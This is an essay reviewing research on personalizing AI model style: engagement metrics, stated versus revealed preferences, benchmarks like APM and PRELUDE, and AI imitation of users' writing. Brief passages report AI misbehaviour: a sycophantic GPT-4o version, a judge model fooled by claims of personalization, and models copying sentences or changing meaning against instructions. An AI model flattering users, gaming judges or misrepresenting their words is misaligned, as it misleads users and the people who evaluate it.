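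Moreishness isn't always harmful in the model either. Suppose a friendlier tone makes answers harder to leave but also more enjoyable, so that *v* rises from 3 to 3 + *p*. The session's value then rises from 10 to about 11.5 when *p* is around 0.55, and falls after that. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximizing engagement works nearly as well as maximizing value when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. They suggest using surveys to find out whether a platform meets these conditions. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, but a small number of responses could show whether longer sessions leave people more or less satisfied.

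In the model, the reflective self is right by assumption. That fits the definition of need as what a person would endorse on reflection, but people can be too hard on themselves. Someone might regret an evening of harmless chat that did them good.

A thumbs-up also doesn't show that a text served the reader, because people can click it on impulse. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable version of its GPT-4o model and considered training on such ratings as one possible cause.

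### Asking people can mislead as well

Asking users what they want can also mislead designers. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 50 people who regularly deal with email at work. Each participant saw 15 pairs of imaginary emails and, for each pair, picked the email they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. The emails varied in how urgent they were, how much effort a reply would take, how important the sender was and whether the request was routine.

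Afterwards, participants ranked those four factors by importance. Urgency came first, with an average rank of 2.06, just ahead of effort at 2.18. But urgency had essentially no correlation with their choices, while effort had a correlation of 0.597.

The researchers then compared three sets of weights for predicting the choices. Weights based on what participants said, with 40% for urgency and 30% for effort, predicted 57.7% of the choices correctly. Equal weights did slightly better, at 58.9%. Weights based on behaviour, with 0% for urgency and 55% for effort, reached 61.3%.

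Lai and colleagues suggest that stressful deadlines are easy to remember, and that wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort. Their data give this some support. Participants mentioned urgency in about 20% of the explanations they gave while choosing, but 66% of participants mentioned it when looking back at the end.

The difference between 57.7% and 61.3% is only about 27 correct predictions over 750 comparisons. The behavioural weights also had an advantage, because the researchers derived them from those same comparisons. Participants ranked urgency and effort almost level, so giving urgency ten points more weight exaggerates the difference they reported. Urgency might also have had opposing effects that cancelled out. Participants seemed keener on help with urgent emails when the request was routine than when it was unfamiliar, although that pattern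 wasn't statistically significant.

The study judged what people said they wanted by what they chose, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to rely on behaviour. If someone says that they want help with urgent emails and then picks the laborious ones, the method counts the statement as the error. In the two-selves model, the statement could equally be the reflective self's view and the choice the impulsive self's. Nobody in the study received a draft, so we can't tell which kind of help would have served them better. The results are a good reason not to treat a settings page as the truth about a user, but they don't show that designers should treat clicks that way instead.

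### The case for respecting choices

Someone who distrusts both users' choices and their statements has to rely on another judge, but developers and experts are not clearly better. The developer hasn't read the lease, doesn't know how much the deposit matters to this tenant and may profit from longer conversations. Experts can have blind spots and interests of their own, and overriding the user on experts' advice is open to the usual objections to paternalism.

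For many features of a text, whether the reader likes them is most of what matters. The use of emoji in an answer, for example, is usually a matter of taste.

Designers can also keep relying on preferences while improving the conditions in which people express them. Beshears and colleagues discuss six approaches: building a statistical model of behaviour that separates people's mistakes from their aims, requiring an active decision, looking at what people choose once they have experience, pooling many people's choices, asking people directly, and looking at what people prefer when they are well informed. For example, an assistant's developer could let users try several styles for a week before choosing one, or tell people which of two answers contains a legal error before they vote for one.

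The argument from respect is strongest when the choice is informed. An assistant should respect a tenant's decision to leave after reading the warning about two months' rent, but a tenant who saw only "try not to worry" hasn't decided anything about the rent. The argument also rests on people's authority over their own affairs, so it supports following this tenant's instructions but gives little support to training an assistant on other people's votes. Using the tone that contractors preferred most often may be sensible, but it needs a different justification.

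### Judging an assistant by its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues justify training on raters' comparisons without treating preference satisfaction as the goal. They argue that the raters were judging "goodness-of-a-kind", such as how well a response follows instructions, rather than reporting what they wanted for themselves. People often make such judgments, as when someone who hates horror films recognises a good one. On this view, the comparisons are evidence about a standard that the assistant should meet.

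Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a system can optimize a score learned from preferences in narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost. Such a score is unlikely to work for a general assistant that helps someone for years. Preferences change over that time, sometimes because people have adapted to bad circumstances or because the system has influenced them. An assistant that aims to satisfy preferences then has to choose between the old ones and the new ones, and preferences alone don't determine which it should serve.

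They propose asking instead what a good assistant would do. It would admit to itself how little it knows about the person's preferences. When the person faces a hard choice, it would help them make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It would recognise that someone's values can take priority over an immediate request, and let those values change without manipulating them. It would also consider other people, and might refuse to help harm them. In the tenant's case, this favours pointing out the two months' rent, asking for the lease, and then letting the tenant decide whether to move out.

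One objection is that somebody has to define a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society should decide collectively, and they don't claim to have a definitive list of standards. Developers would still train on human judgments, and a rater asked which answer is more helpful can be swayed by a charming tone, just as a user can. But asking raters to apply a standard makes some mistakes easier to find. If a rater calls a legal answer accurate, someone can check it against the law, whereas there is nothing to check if the rater only says they liked it.

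Under this approach, a good assistant still needs to learn about each user, including whether this tenant likes headings or a blunt tone. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against carrying preferences over from one context to another without good reason, and inferring how someone wants to read an answer from how they type a question is a clear example.

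## Predicting what users want to read from how they write

If how people write correlates with what they like to read, an assistant could reasonably infer one from the other, but users may still prefer a style unlike their own. For example, if people who write hurried messages tend to like warm, carefully written replies, their writing predicts that they don't want an assistant to mirror it. So evidence that writing predicts preference isn't necessarily evidence for mirroring.

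### Mirroring as a matrix

In the equation p = C a, from the APM benchmark by Spohn and colleagues, the matrix *C* maps traits to preferences. Writing can predict preference if *C* has any nonzero entry. Mirroring also requires traits and preferences to be on the same axes and *C* to be close to the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose the axes are length, formality and warmth. The tenant's message about the deposit is short and informal, and neither warm nor cold, so *a* = (−1, −1, 0). If *C* is the identity matrix, *p* is also (−1, −1, 0), and the tenant wants short, informal answers and doesn't mind how warm they are. But *C* might look like this instead:

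| | Writes at length | Writes formally | Writes warmly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Wants length** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Wants formality** | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| **Wants warmth** | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying each row by *a* and adding the products gives the tenant's preferences. The length row gives 0, the formality row gives −0.5 × −1 = 0.5, and the warmth row gives −1 × −1 = 1. This tenant has no preference about length, mildly prefers formal writing and strongly prefers warmth.

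A reply's score is the sum of its qualities, each multiplied by the tenant's preference for it. A mirrored reply, (−1, −1, 0), scores 2 under the identity matrix but −0.5 under the other matrix. A warm reply of medium length in full sentences, (0, 1, 1), scores −1 under the identity matrix and 1.5 under the other. The tenant's message is the same in both cases, so a designer can't tell from it which matrix is right.

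### A benchmark with made-up tastes

Spohn and colleagues draw the matrix *C* at random for each run of the benchmark and hide it from the systems they test. They don't try to find the matrix that describes real people. In their main tests, each writing trait goes with exactly one response quality, which the user either wants or wants to avoid. For example, enthusiastic writers might want persuasive answers in one run and want to avoid casual ones in the next.

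One reason to use a random *C* is to rule out stereotypes. A model might predict that anxious people want gentle answers, and a benchmark built on the same assumption would reward that prediction. With a random *C*, such predictions don't improve the score on average.

The other reason is that a language model judges the responses, and such judges are easy to fool. In a side experiment, the researchers told Qwen-3.5-27B, an open-weight model, to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. The judge's average rating for personalization rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10.

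In the benchmark itself, the judge answers narrower questions, such as how persuasive or how casual a response is. The reward for a response *y* is the sum of these ratings, J_j(y), each weighted by how much the user wants that quality:

r = Σ p_j J_j(y)

Spohn and colleagues prove that an assistant that ignores the user's history can expect a reward of exactly zero, however biased the judge is. The proof needs every entry of *C* to average zero over the random draws, and *C* to be independent of the user, the prompt and the response. Because *p* = *C a*, the reward is a sum of terms that each contain one entry of *C*. Independence allows the expected value of each term to be split in two:

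E[C_ji a_i J_j(y)] = E[C_ji] × E[a_i J_j(y)] = 0

For example, if the judge overestimates how persuasive every answer is, the error helps the assistant when users want persuasive answers and hurts it just as much when they don't.

The same algebra applies to an assistant that always mirrors its user. Its replies depend on the user's history but not on *C*, so every term still averages zero. A system can average above zero only by learning the hidden mapping from feedback. APM is therefore a sensible test of whether a system can learn a link between writing and preference when one exists. But it can't show whether real people have such a link, and a mirroring assistant would score zero on average even if real users loved it.

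Mirroring would also be hard to define on most of the benchmark's axes. "Prescriptive" is both a writing trait and a response quality, and verbose writing is close to elaborate answering. But writing traits such as being anxious or tech-savvy have no obvious counterpart among response qualities such as acknowledging uncertainty and presenting several perspectives.

### Learning the mapping from feedback

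Spohn and colleagues compared three ways of learning the mapping from how users write to what they want to read. Each system receives a few of the user's past prompts, and during training it can request scores for candidate responses from simulated users.

- Retrieval finds the three training users whose histories most resemble the new user's and adds information about their tastes to the prompt. One version adds examples of responses they scored highest and lowest, and another adds written summaries of what they liked.
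- Prompt optimization turns the history into a list of numbers that the model reads like an extra word at the start of the prompt. Training adjusts this conversion, along with a small set of added model weights, to favour responses that users scored highly.
- Routing trains a classifier to guess which one quality matters most to the user, and whether they want it or want to avoid it. The guess becomes a plain instruction, such as "avoid being persuasive".

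Each win-loss ratio in the table is the number of users for whom the system's response beat an ordinary one, divided by the number for whom it did worse. The last row shows the results when the researchers skipped the classifier and supplied the right instruction.

| System | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No personalization | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Retrieval with examples | 0.99 | 1.17 |
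| Retrieval with summaries | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Prompt optimization | 1.00 | – |
| Routing | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Correct instruction supplied | 1.64 | 2.88 |

A ratio of 1.79 means that, excluding ties, the routed response won for about 64% of users. Supplying the correct instruction raised that to only 74%, partly because a short factual question leaves little room for style. Retrieval with examples often matched people who asked about similar topics, even when their styles differed.

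Routing worked much better with more data. Its ratio on Qwen was 1.52 with one past prompt, 1.79 with two and 2.21 with four. With 500 training users instead of 4,000, the ratio fell to 1.23. As a side effect, routing lowered Qwen's accuracy from 81.0% to 70.5% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and from 92.9% to 78.8% on a test for age bias.

All of these users are simulated. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrote stock prompts to display each user's trait, and the same model judged the responses. Spohn and colleagues explain that no large collection of real conversations labelled for style exists, and that collecting human judgments on this scale would have cost too much.

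The rewritten prompts make the users' traits obvious. The phrase "nervous about" was more than 6,000 times as common in the anxious users' prompts as in the comparison prompts, and "super excited" was more than 2,000 times as common in the enthusiastic users' prompts. A real tenant who is nervous about a deposit may only ask whether the landlord can keep it. The simulated users' tastes also follow entirely from their traits, but real people who write alike may want different things. Both simplifications make classification easier, so 1.79 probably overstates how well routing would work with real people.

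### Voters in Chatbot Arena

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) comes closest to a direct test with real people. It uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt, see answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Of the 13,383 users in the data, 115 had voted at least 25 times.

For each of these people, the researchers calculated personal ratings of 20 models using two methods. The Elo system from chess updates the ratings after every vote, while the Bradley–Terry model fits all the votes together using the same formula as the reward models described earlier.

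They then described each person's prompts by topic and style. A program called FastTopic found ten topics in the whole collection and estimated each user's mix of them. Another program, LISA, scored every prompt on 768 style features with readable descriptions, such as whether the writer sounds blunt or leaves out articles. The researchers averaged these scores for each user. A neural network then used the resulting 778 numbers to predict the user's 20 ratings.

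A predictor that, much like a public leaderboard, predicts the average ratings for every user had an average error of 0.688 standard deviations for Elo ratings and 0.510 for Bradley–Terry. The network's error was 0.450 for both, which is 35% and 12% lower.

This suggests that people's prompts contain some information about which models they like. But the network always received topic and style together, so we can't tell from these figures how much style contributed. A programmer may prefer a model because its code runs, and a programmer's prompts look different from a novelist's. The style features also pick up some topic, since they include avoiding numbers and words about motion, both of which depend partly on what someone is asking about. A comparison with a network that received only topics would have helped.

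The network also predicted ratings of models, which differ in accuracy and in what they refuse to answer, as well as in tone and length. An assistant that adapts its style needs to know which styles a person likes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that someone who asks technical questions in formal language probably benefits from a precise model, and that someone who writes playful fragments may prefer a more conversational one. That is plausible, but they didn't test whether people who write in fragments like reading short or informal answers.

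The network also learned from only 97 people, and the reported errors come from the remaining 18. The researchers used those same 18 people to choose between network designs, so part of the improvement may come from picking a design that happened to suit them. A third group, kept aside until the design was chosen, would have given a fairer result.

Finally, each person's ratings rest on few votes. Every vote involves two models, so 25 votes give each of 20 models an average of 2.5 appearances. Suppose someone would prefer a certain model's answers 60% of the time but sees it only three times. The chance that it wins no more than once is:

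0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² ≈ 0.35

About a third of the time, a model that the user tends to like would look worse than average based on the votes.

This also makes it harder to interpret the study's main finding, that personal rankings differ sharply from the overall ranking. The average correlation between them was 0.43 using Elo but only 0.04 using Bradley–Terry. Gârbacea and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that preferences differ widely. But both figures come from the same votes, and with so few votes per model, personal rankings would vary a lot even if everyone had the same tastes.

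### Learning from edits and writing samples

Other researchers infer preferences from text that users correct or write themselves. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) introduced PRELUDE, a test that much of this work builds on. An assistant drafts a summary or email, the user edits it, and the assistant tries to reduce the amount of editing over time. PRELUDE measures the editing in each round as the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the edited version. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process.

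The researchers' method, CIPHER, uses a language model to infer a short description of the user's taste from each edit, such as "bullet points". For each new document, it looks up the descriptions from the most similar earlier documents, combines them and uses the result to write a draft.

Gao and colleagues also used simulated users. They gave each type of document a hidden preference, such as brief bullet points for encyclopedia articles and playful storytelling aimed at young children for news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4 acted as the user, checking whether each draft fitted the preference and rewriting it if not. Over 200 rounds, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails.

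Simpler methods assumed the user had one preference for everything. On emails they still beat an assistant that learned nothing, but on summaries they did worse, with drafts that needed about 58,000 and 65,000 tokens of edits compared with 48,000. This shows that mirroring is risky when it treats someone's style in one setting as their style everywhere. It doesn't show how much real people's tastes vary, because the experiment's hidden preferences were designed to differ by document type.

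Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues developed PROSE, a drafting method that compares its own drafts with the user's writing. They objected to learning from edits because a user who starts from the assistant's draft will keep much of it, so the result reflects the assistant's style as well as the user's. In PLUME, their replacement test, the assistant and the user write independently. GPT-4o plays the user and follows a hidden list of style instructions.

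PROSE scored 33 percentage points higher than CIPHER on a scale where 0% is an assistant that knows nothing about the user and 100% is one that has the hidden list. Pasting earlier samples into the prompt did better than PROSE on average, and combining the two worked best. Although the simulated users always followed their lists, PROSE recovered the lists poorly. When a model rated how closely PROSE's descriptions matched the real lists, they averaged 1.49, while the real lists scored 3.87.

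In PLUME, a simulated user's writing reveals their preferences because the same hidden list of preferences generates the writing samples and serves as the correct answer. If the tenant were a PLUME user, the misspelling "depsit" would count as something they want to read.

### Real people and simulated ones

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with simulated users and then with people. Both groups edited summaries of Wikipedia articles to suit an assigned audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. Unlike the baseline, some versions of the assistant were designed to learn from the edits. They either were given the last five pairs of drafts and edits or kept a running list of inferred preferences.

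When GPT-4o played the user, both learning methods beat the baseline after a single edit and then stopped improving. When people were the users, the assistant that saw earlier pairs did not improve significantly between the first summary and the last. The version with the running list did improve, but only eight people used it, and they all seemed to be deleting sentences and rewording very little. Gröner and Chiou suspect that this version's longer loading times had tired people or driven the more careful ones away. They concluded that neither method helped people enough to justify the extra computation.

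Summaries for the children's audience averaged 157 tokens when GPT-4o edited them as a simulated user and 88 when people did. The simulated edits were also easier to read and more repetitive in vocabulary. Gröner and Chiou describe the model's style as more extreme and more consistent than people's, which would make its preferences easier to infer. The APM prompts seem to have the same problem, since they state the user's nervousness so openly.

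Of the 64 people who finished the human experiment, the researchers excluded 18 for rushing and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. That left 8 to 13 people in each version, too few to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers also tested only GPT-4o, and current models may imitate people better.

An unchanged draft is ambiguous too, because the reader may have been satisfied or may not have bothered to edit it. Participants' ratings of how well the original summaries suited the audience correlated at only 0.37 with how little they changed the summaries. Even a perfect record of the edits would have shown only what participants thought suited children or managers, which may have little to do with what they like to read themselves.

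### Personality and style sliders

In *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) measured reading preference more directly. They recruited ten people in the UK, aged 20 to 30, who used AI models every day. Participants filled in questionnaires about their personality and trust in language models, then adjusted the style of answers to three questions.

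The answers could vary on nine features, including friendliness, richness of detail, complexity and use of metaphor. Each feature had three levels, which gave 3 × 3⁹ = 59,049 possible answers. Nobody could compare them all, so participants changed one feature at a time, kept the version they liked best and moved on to the next. They couldn't see the names of the features, so they had to judge the text itself rather than pick a label that sounded good.

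Overall, participants preferred friendlier answers. But more extraverted participants leaned towards less friendly, less detailed and less complex answers. The friendliness result is the opposite of what one would expect if outgoing people liked outgoing prose. More open participants preferred complex, figurative and authoritative answers, which is closer to what one might guess.

These findings aren't reliable enough to build on. After filtering, 162 choices remained, and the researchers' statistical model doesn't account for which person made each one. We can learn more about one extravert from several of their choices, but little about extraverts in general. With ten people, a correlation between a trait and a taste has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and few correlations with personality are that strong. Chevi and colleagues call the study preliminary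 and advise caution.

They also measured personality with questionnaires and didn't collect samples of participants' writing. An extravert may write long chatty messages to friends and three-word prompts to an assistant. The study is therefore about whether personality predicts reading preference, and says nothing directly about writing style. (Whether people benefit from an assistant with a personality like their own is a separate matter again.)

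### What a decisive study would measure

These studies use "preference" to mean quite different things:

| Study | Evidence about the user | What counts as the true preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spohn and colleagues | Simulated prompts | Tastes assigned by a random matrix |
| Gârbacea and colleagues | Real prompts | Personal ratings of 20 models |
| Gao and colleagues | Mostly simulated edits | A hidden description for each type of document |
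| Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues | Simulated writing samples | A hidden list of style instructions |
| Gröner and Chiou | Real and simulated edits | What the editor thinks suits an assigned audience |
| Chevi and colleagues | Personality questionnaires | The answer style a person picked |

Only Gârbacea and colleagues used real people's prompts, and only Chevi and colleagues let people choose between answer styles for themselves. A decisive study would use people's own prompts and have those same people choose between answer styles.

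A study of whether people's writing predicts what they want to read would start with prompts they had already sent for their own purposes. The prompts would span several weeks and come from both phones and computers, so that one hurried message didn't define anyone's style. The same people would then choose between answers that contained the same facts and differed in one feature of style, with the labels hidden. Choices would be better than a questionnaire because the email users studied by Lai and colleagues ranked urgency first, then mostly ignored it when choosing. Everyone would see some of the same questions, so that differences in topic weren't mistaken for differences in taste.

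A fuller version of the equation shows what the researchers would need to estimate:

p = m + C a + B t + e

Here *m* is what the average user wants, *t* describes the topic, *B* converts topics into preferences as *C* does for writing traits, and *e* is whatever the other terms can't explain. The average can outweigh the effect of a user's writing style. Suppose 80% of people who write in lower case prefer answers with normal capital letters, as do 95% of everyone else. Lower-case writers would then be more likely than others to prefer lower-case answers, and the diagonal entry of *C* would be positive, as mirroring requires. But mirroring them would still be wrong for four in five. Mirroring therefore has to beat the best single style for everyone, which is much harder than beating chance.

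The study would also need enough people. If the correlation between a writing trait and the matching preference were 0.2, researchers would need about 200 users for an 80% chance of detecting it. Even a correlation they could detect might not be much use. If tastes were evenly split and both measures followed a normal distribution, a correlation of *r* would mean that people fell on the same side of average for both with probability:

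1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For *r* = 0.2 this is about 56%, so mirroring would suit slightly more people than tossing a coin would. For *r* = 0.5 it is 67%.

Researchers should show people some pairs of answers again a few weeks later, because people don't always agree with themselves. If they make the same choice 70% of the time, and are about equally consistent on every pair, even a perfect predictor would be right only about 82% of the time. Without that figure, researchers might mistake randomness in people's choices for errors the predictor could have avoided.

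An easier first step would be to analyse existing votes. Chevi and colleagues also analysed three collections of votes, including one from Chatbot Arena, and found that the style of the answers helped predict which ones people chose, though the features that mattered differed between the collections. They had no information about the voters. Gârbacea and colleagues measured how Arena voters write but not the style of the answers they chose. Combining the two analyses would show whether people who write short prompts tend to vote for shorter answers, although the answers would also differ in accuracy.

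Any method that predicts reading preferences from people's prompts should also be compared with simply asking them. An assistant could show a new user five pairs of answers and record which answer they preferred in each. If those five choices predicted the user's later choices better than months of prompts did, there would be little reason to analyse the prompts for this purpose.

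## Writing on the user's behalf

Suppose the tenant decides to leave early and asks the assistant to draft a letter to the landlord. The best draft by the standard used in PROSE and PRELUDE would be the one closest to the tenant's own version. But a tenant who types "depsit" may want a letter that doesn't sound like them.

### How researchers measure imitation

Most of the tests come from forensic work, where analysts try to identify the author of a disputed text. In authorship attribution, a program picks the most likely author from a list of candidates. In authorship verification, it compares two texts and estimates whether the same person wrote both. Researchers can run either kind of program on an AI model's imitations of a writer and count how often it attributes them to that writer.

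A third method uses style embeddings. A program turns each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, and its training pushes texts by the same author to point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts with vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Some researchers report distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity.

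Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, worked out how to interpret these numbers for Amazon reviews, using the embedding program LUAR. Two reviews were 0.197 apart on average if the same person wrote them, and 0.371 apart if different people did. A cut-off of about 0.265 best separated the two groups, so they counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the author's real reviews was below that.

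A high score doesn't help decide how to answer the user. An answer about the deposit that passed all three tests would read like one of the tenant's own hurried messages, whether or not the tenant wanted that.

Even tests of resemblance give inconsistent results. Sawant (2026), in *PersonalBench*, had a small open-weight model imitate 50 bloggers and scored the 1,000 imitations with LUAR, with a language-model judge, and by comparing common words such as "the" and "of". Correlations between the three scores were all below 0.07. The judge checked each text against a list of the blogger's stylistic traits. By its count, imitations written from a similar list showed 54% of the traits, while the bloggers' real posts showed only 43%. Because an imitation can't resemble an author's writing more than the real thing does, Sawant concluded that the judge was rewarding the model for following a checklist.

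### News and email, blogs and forums

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the writing of 400 ordinary authors. In each test, a model received a summary of a text and five samples of its author's other writing, then wrote its own version of the text. The researchers also gave four of the models the summary alone.

The table shows results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators. An attribution counts as correct if the real author is among the program's five best guesses, which would happen by chance 3% to 10% of the time.

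| Kind of writing | Attribution, summary only | Attribution, with samples | Verification, summary only | Verification, with samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 88% | 92% | 94% | 97% |
| Email | 29% | 60% | 86% | 96% |
| Forum posts | 19% | 36% | 53% | 66% |
| Blogs | 20% | 44% | 10% | 21% |

Wang and colleagues concluded that models can approximate people's style in news and email but do poorly in forums and blogs. I'd discount the news result, since the model scored almost as well without seeing any of the journalist's writing. This is probably because journalists tend to stick to their own subjects and the scoring program recognised the subject. The email result is better evidence, since giving the model samples of the person's writing doubled the attribution score. The verification score is less informative for email, because 86% of emails passed without any samples.

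The bloggers were hard to imitate even though they had styles of their own. The attribution programs put the right blogger in their top five for 95.5% of real posts, so they were detecting something that the models failed to reproduce.

Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitation worse, cutting attribution for email from 69% to 36% on average across three models. The researchers suspect that a narrow set of samples shows too little of the author's range. A tenant might therefore get a better imitation by supplying emails on different topics than only old complaints about deposits. The study doesn't cover a tenant who has only text messages to offer, because the samples were always the same kind of writing as the new text.

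### Borrowed sentences

Gupta and Ishihara tested six models available in January 2026. They picked 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles, gave each model three of a reviewer's reviews and asked for a new one about a different kind of product. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.5% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.

Gemini 3 Pro reached 32.5%, but largely by copying. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples. The researchers found 58 matches when they compared the reviewers' own reviews with one another. With a more detailed prompt that prohibited copying, the model still produced 690. In one case, it took a reviewer's sentence about a Proctor-Silex and replaced the brand with "the off-brand torture device".

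A style score doesn't show whether an assistant has imitated the user's style or copied sentences from the user's old emails. The difference would matter to the tenant, because a copied sentence might mention a repair that the landlord has since made.

Newer models, or models trained further on one person's writing, may do better. But Wang and colleagues point out that most users have too few writing samples for such training, and that keeping a separate model for each user would be expensive.

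### Editing a draft until it sounds right

If the model can't reproduce someone's style, the user can try to restore it by editing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 81 people. Each participant chose six writing tasks where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. They wrote two of the texts alone. For the other four, they listed some details, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft, and they edited it to sound like themselves.

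Some participants changed "cozy" to "comfortable" or cut a phrase about boundless generosity down to "an amazing man". Others added British spellings or religious language. Some edits introduced apparent typos, which brought the text closer to the participant's own style.

As measured by LUAR, editing made the drafts more similar to the participants' unassisted writing by about half a standard deviation, and less similar to AI text by about 0.4. But the edited drafts were still closer to AI text than to the participants' own writing, by 1.43 standard deviations. A participant's edited drafts were also more similar to other participants' edited drafts than to anything that participant had written alone.

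But the participants rated their edited drafts just as representative of their style as the texts they had written without help, with a difference of only 0.01 standard deviations. Their ratings correlated weakly with LUAR's scores (0.24).

Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations. People may overlook signs of AI writing once they have removed the best-known ones, such as em dashes, or LUAR may measure habits that people don't consider part of their style. The study doesn't show which is right, and it may overstate the gap because participants' unassisted texts were for different tasks from the ones they edited. The letters also never reached anyone, so no recipient judged them. A brother who received the apology, for example, might be a better judge than either LUAR or the writer.

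Afterwards, 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit AI drafts for this kind of writing in future, 20 would rather write alone, and three would use the drafts unedited.

### Preferring the AI's version

Users may not care most about sounding like themselves. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their views on political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph from the person's own paragraph, their bullet points or only their rating of how strongly they agreed. Participants could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then chose which version they would use to explain that opinion to someone.

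People who had written their own paragraph preferred the AI's in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. Saving effort doesn't explain the choice, because they had already done the writing. They edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time.

The researchers then showed both kinds of paragraph to 10,017 readers without mentioning AI. On scales from 0 to 100, readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. They rated the writers of those paragraphs 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic and 4.5 points more politically extreme. They also judged these writers to be better educated and richer, and were more likely to think they were native English speakers.

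Writers welcomed some of these changes. They rated seeming clearer 81 out of 100 for acceptability, but seeming more extreme 35. Yet when researchers warned a second group that AI tends to make people's opinions look more extreme, the warning had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it.

In a third group, the researchers had the model write several paragraphs and picked the one predicted to come closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the increase in apparent extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers then preferred the AI's paragraph in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. Paragraphs that seem less extreme also tend to seem less confident and less clear, and writers liked seeming confident and clear. Training an assistant on writers' preferences would therefore teach it to misrepresent its users slightly.

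The stakes were low, and people might check a real letter more carefully. The models also had no samples of the participants' earlier writing, so the study doesn't show whether people would prefer a polished draft to a good imitation of their own writing. It does show that many people will put their name to a text that gives readers a different impression of them.

### Less variety between writers

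If many people accept similar help, their writing becomes more alike. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarizes a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues, who analysed more than 880,000 texts, including news articles, social media posts and speeches. They also had three older models, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, rewrite thousands of human-written texts. The rewrites varied 21% to 50% less in complexity than the originals.

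AI rewriting also removed some clues about the writers. Programs that guess personal characteristics from text became six percentage points less accurate on average. The link between extraversion and pronoun use weakened, but the link between neuroticism and negative-emotion words survived, so a worried friend may still sound worried after an AI rewrite.

The rewritten texts mostly kept their meaning by one measure, with 87% scoring above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to the original. However, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when told to correct only the grammar. Both could be true, because a small change in wording can matter a lot. For example, changing "I may leave in March" to "I will be leaving in March" barely alters the text of a letter, but the new version could count as giving notice.

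In another experiment in the same paper, heavy use of AI led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were meant to answer. This looks like the opposite of what Röttger and colleagues found. The results may differ because Röttger's participants had to state a position before the AI wrote anything, which the model could then exaggerate.

### What the recipient wants to know

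A polished letter could protect the tenant from prejudice, because a landlord might dismiss a misspelt letter but take a fluent one seriously, even though both make the same legal point. People whose own writing undersells them have the most to gain. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, writers whose own paragraphs made them seem unusually unconfident gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence from AI help, while those who already seemed very confident gained 2.6.

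When AI changes a reader's impression of the writer, the reader may be relying on that impression. Röttger and colleagues gave 802 readers 20p each and let them pass some of it to the writer of a paragraph. The readers knew that the researchers would triple the amount and that the writer could return a share. They gave 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The increase was 0.58p when AI had changed readers' impressions only a little, and 2.49p when it had changed them a lot. The AI-assisted and unassisted paragraphs came from the same pool of writers, so the extra trust was a response to the prose rather than to differences between the writers.

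Recipients also care how much effort the sender made. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six studies with 3,935 British participants, which found that people thought worse of those who handed tasks to AI. According to the University of Kent's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, the effect was strongest for personal messages, even when they were well written and the senders were open about using AI. The article mentions a newlywed who was deeply hurt to learn that ChatGPT had written her partner's vows.

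Most senders never face that reaction, because they don't say that they used AI. *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, a study of 647 people by Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar, found that recipients form overly positive impressions of senders from their messages, despite how common AI writing has become.

Better imitation would solve only part of this problem. A draft that matched the tenant's voice perfectly would give the landlord a truer idea of who was writing than a polished one would. But if the tenant were apologizing to a friend, better imitation would make it harder for the friend to tell that the tenant hadn't found the words themselves.

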